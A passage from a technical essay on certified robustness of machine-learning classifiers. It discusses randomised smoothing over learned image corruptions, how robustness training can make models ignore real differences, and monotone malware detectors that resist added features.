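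Inverse sets are hard to compute for photographs. Wong and Kolter's generator turns clean pictures into corrupted ones, so it does not produce the possible originals of a corrupted picture. One could train a second generator on the same pairs in reverse and certify a classifier over its outputs. That generator would have to make up the detail that the corruption removed, and the certificate would cover the true original only if the generator could produce it.

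### Certificates from a learned generator

Wong and Kolter obtained certificates for corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures with randomised smoothing. For an input x, this method draws many random codes z with a standard deviation of σ, gives each generated picture g(z, x) to the classifier, and takes a vote. If the winning label's true share of the vote is at least p, the vote cannot change when all the codes shift by less than

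σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The sampled vote gives only an estimate of p, so each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. With 10,000 samples, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 3.2σ. Wong and Kolter chose three values of σ to make this maximum equal to 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the 12 training corruptions | Accuracy on three new corruptions | Certified at radius 2.7 | Certified at radius 3.9 |
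|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 84.2% | 34.7% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.9% | 66.1% | 15.3% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 65.0% | 86.7% | 39.4% |

No picture was certified at a radius of 10.2. In the last row, certified accuracy at 2.7 equals clean accuracy and then falls by more than half at 3.9, so the 86.7% may be a copying error.

The meaning of these figures depends on whether the generator received the corrupted picture or its clean original. The algorithm gives it "a datapoint x", which could be either, and Wong and Kolter's description of the experiment does not specify which they used in the tests on corrupted pictures. The generator probably received the corrupted pictures, unless Wong and Kolter measured these accuracies without it. The classifier sees x only through g(z, x), so if the generator had received the clean originals, these tests would have repeated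 the clean test, and the results would have differed only by chance. Accuracy on the new corruptions was instead up to 21.7 percentage points lower.

When corruptions are one-way, a certificate at a corrupted picture covers further corruption of that picture. It also depends on how the generator handles corrupted inputs, which it never received in training. The certified accuracies in the table are presumably for clean test pictures. They are valid for corruptions of a known original, but a system that has the original can classify it directly.

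Even a certificate at the clean original does not automatically apply to a corrupted picture that arrives later. Suppose an attacker uses the code δ to produce x′ = g(δ, x). The certificate concerns a vote over g(δ + z, x), in which the generator still has the original. A system that receives x′ takes a vote over g(z, x′) instead. The two votes are the same if

g(z, g(δ, x)) = g(δ + z, x).

Gaussian blur has this additive property when it is parameterized by variance. Adding noise to pixels has it too, which is why smoothing works for such noise without the original image. The training of Wong and Kolter's generator does not enforce it.

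A blog post by Wong and Kolter's group, locuslab (2020), demonstrates the method on a clean picture of a frog. The certified radius is about 0.0005, while the codes for the frog's 12 corruptions extend to 10.6. The example used very little noise and a classifier without robust training, so it shows how the method works rather than how well it can perform.

For lighting, the received picture is a more natural starting point, since the generator learned from random pairs of photographs of the same scene. Wong and Kolter's smoothed model labelled the material correctly for 30.7% of pixels. For 12.4% of pixels, the label was both correct and certified at a radius of 7.35, which covers half of the codes for real changes of lighting.

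### Classifiers that ignore real differences

A certificate over a larger set is stronger, but if the set contains inputs with different correct labels, the certificate proves that the classifier makes a mistake. A classifier that gives the same label to "Most patients tolerated the drug well" and "Few patients tolerated the drug well" must be wrong about one of them. Training for robustness over a set that contains both sentences teaches the classifier to ignore the difference between "most" and "few".

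Tests that only use harmless alterations cannot detect when a model is too insensitive, because a classifier that ignores its input passes them all. Some vision-language models that kept giving the same answers as blur removed the objects from a picture would look robust in such a test. A better test also includes changes that should alter the answer, such as the changed numbers in Liu, Zhao and colleagues' mathematics problems. Reporting how often answers wrongly stay the same, alongside how often they agree across faithful rewordings, would show whether robustness training had made a model too insensitive.

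Wong and Kolter's comparison of CIFAR-10 classifiers offers only indirect evidence:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% |
| Against pixel changes, limited by the sum of their squares | 90.8% | 74.4% |
| Against pixel changes, limited by the largest one | 89.7% | 71.2% |
| Against the learned corruptions | 94.6% | 90.3% |

The lower accuracy of the two classifiers trained against pixel changes may come from learning to ignore fine detail that helps with clean pictures. But Wong and Kolter downloaded both models ready-made, so differences in design or training data may also explain it. The smoothed classifiers give a closer comparison. Raising σ from 1.22 to 3.19 lowered their clean accuracy from 94.0% to 86.7%. This fits the idea that requiring one answer across a wider range of corruptions hides useful differences, but it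 does not show which differences the classifier missed.

The lost difference is plain in Jia and colleagues' merged group of neighbouring words, which put "good" and "bad" together.

### Monotone classifiers

Direction does help when only one kind of mistake matters, as in malware detection. Attackers want malicious programs to pass as harmless, and have little reason to want the opposite. Some changes are also much easier to make than to reverse. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, point out that anyone can remove Microsoft's digital signature from a program, but a malware author would struggle to obtain one. Adding an unused library function is also easy, while removing a function the program uses means finding another way to do its work.

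Suppose that each program is a list of features with the value 0 or 1, and that the attacker can easily change a 0 to a 1 but not the reverse. Write x ≤ x′ if no feature is lower in x′ than in x. A classifier f, which outputs 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "harmless", is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

No number of easy changes can then make a detected program look harmless, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier.

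Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state the condition for programs in general. They write P ≤ P′ if the attacker can turn program P into P′ with the available changes, which makes the relation a preorder, like unlimited blur. A detector with threshold τ is robust if

P ≤ P′ and f(P) ≥ τ together imply f(P′) ≥ τ.

A certificate requires the detector's label to stay the same after additions to a program. The one-way condition requires this only for programs labelled malicious, so a label of harmless may change to malicious. Suppose that additions can turn a harmless program and a malicious one into the same third program. If labels could never change, all three programs would need the same label. Under the one-way condition, the detector can label the third program malicious and still label the first harmless.

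Gimenez and colleagues prove that a detector is robust if the attacker's changes never lower a feature and the classifier is monotone. They also argue that every robust detector is monotone once its features take a suitable form. The second claim holds for the yes-or-no decision but not necessarily for the score, because a detector with a threshold of 0.5 is still robust when an addition lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.8.

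The robustness claim depends on the choice of features. Adding text to a program never lowers the number of times a character occurs, but it can lower that character's share of the total, so shares are unsafe features. Incer and colleagues dropped five of 13 categories of features, including the internet addresses a program contacts, mostly because an attacker could change them too easily. An attacker can also replace a library import that loads at the start with an identical one that loads later, so Incer and colleagues merged these two features into one. The merge is harmless because both imports give access to the same functions.

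In tests on more than a million programs, their detector found 62% of malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless programs. This was a drop of about 13% from an ordinary classifier that could use all the features. Part of the drop comes from the features the detector could not use. A monotone classifier also has to ignore signs that a program is harmless if an attacker could add them. Like the image classifiers, it gives up useful information for robustness, but here the attacker could have forged that information.

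Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, try to reduce this cost. Many detectors for Android apps in effect add up the contributions of an app's features. If a suspicious feature contributes 3 and each harmless one −1, four harmless additions outweigh it. Their detector, MalSets, computes several numbers for each feature and keeps only the largest value of each number across the whole app. An added feature can raise these maxima but never lower them. The last layer gives them only non-negative weights, so

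f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S),

where S is the set of the app's features and o is the set that the attacker adds.

In the experiments, five kinds of attack added as many as 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app. None evaded MalSets, as the proof guarantees. More informatively, Herzog and colleagues report that MalSets also matched or exceeded earlier detectors when there was no attack, even though signs of harmlessness cannot lower its score.

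A monotone classifier's guarantee does not cover removals. Microsoft notes in an explanation of monotone models that an attacker could evade them by removing malicious features, and Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their threat model. In the experiments in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotone classifiers had better verified accuracy against insertions into PDF files, but two of the models trained for both insertions and deletions withstood unrestricted attacks better.

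Monotonicity also requires that additions leave the correct label unchanged. This is reasonable for spam, since senders have long added innocent words to get past filters and the message is still spam. It fails for statements about a drug, because adding "never" to "Most patients tolerated the drug well" makes the statement unfavourable. A classifier whose label can't change from "favourable" to "unfavourable" when words are added would have to keep the old label.
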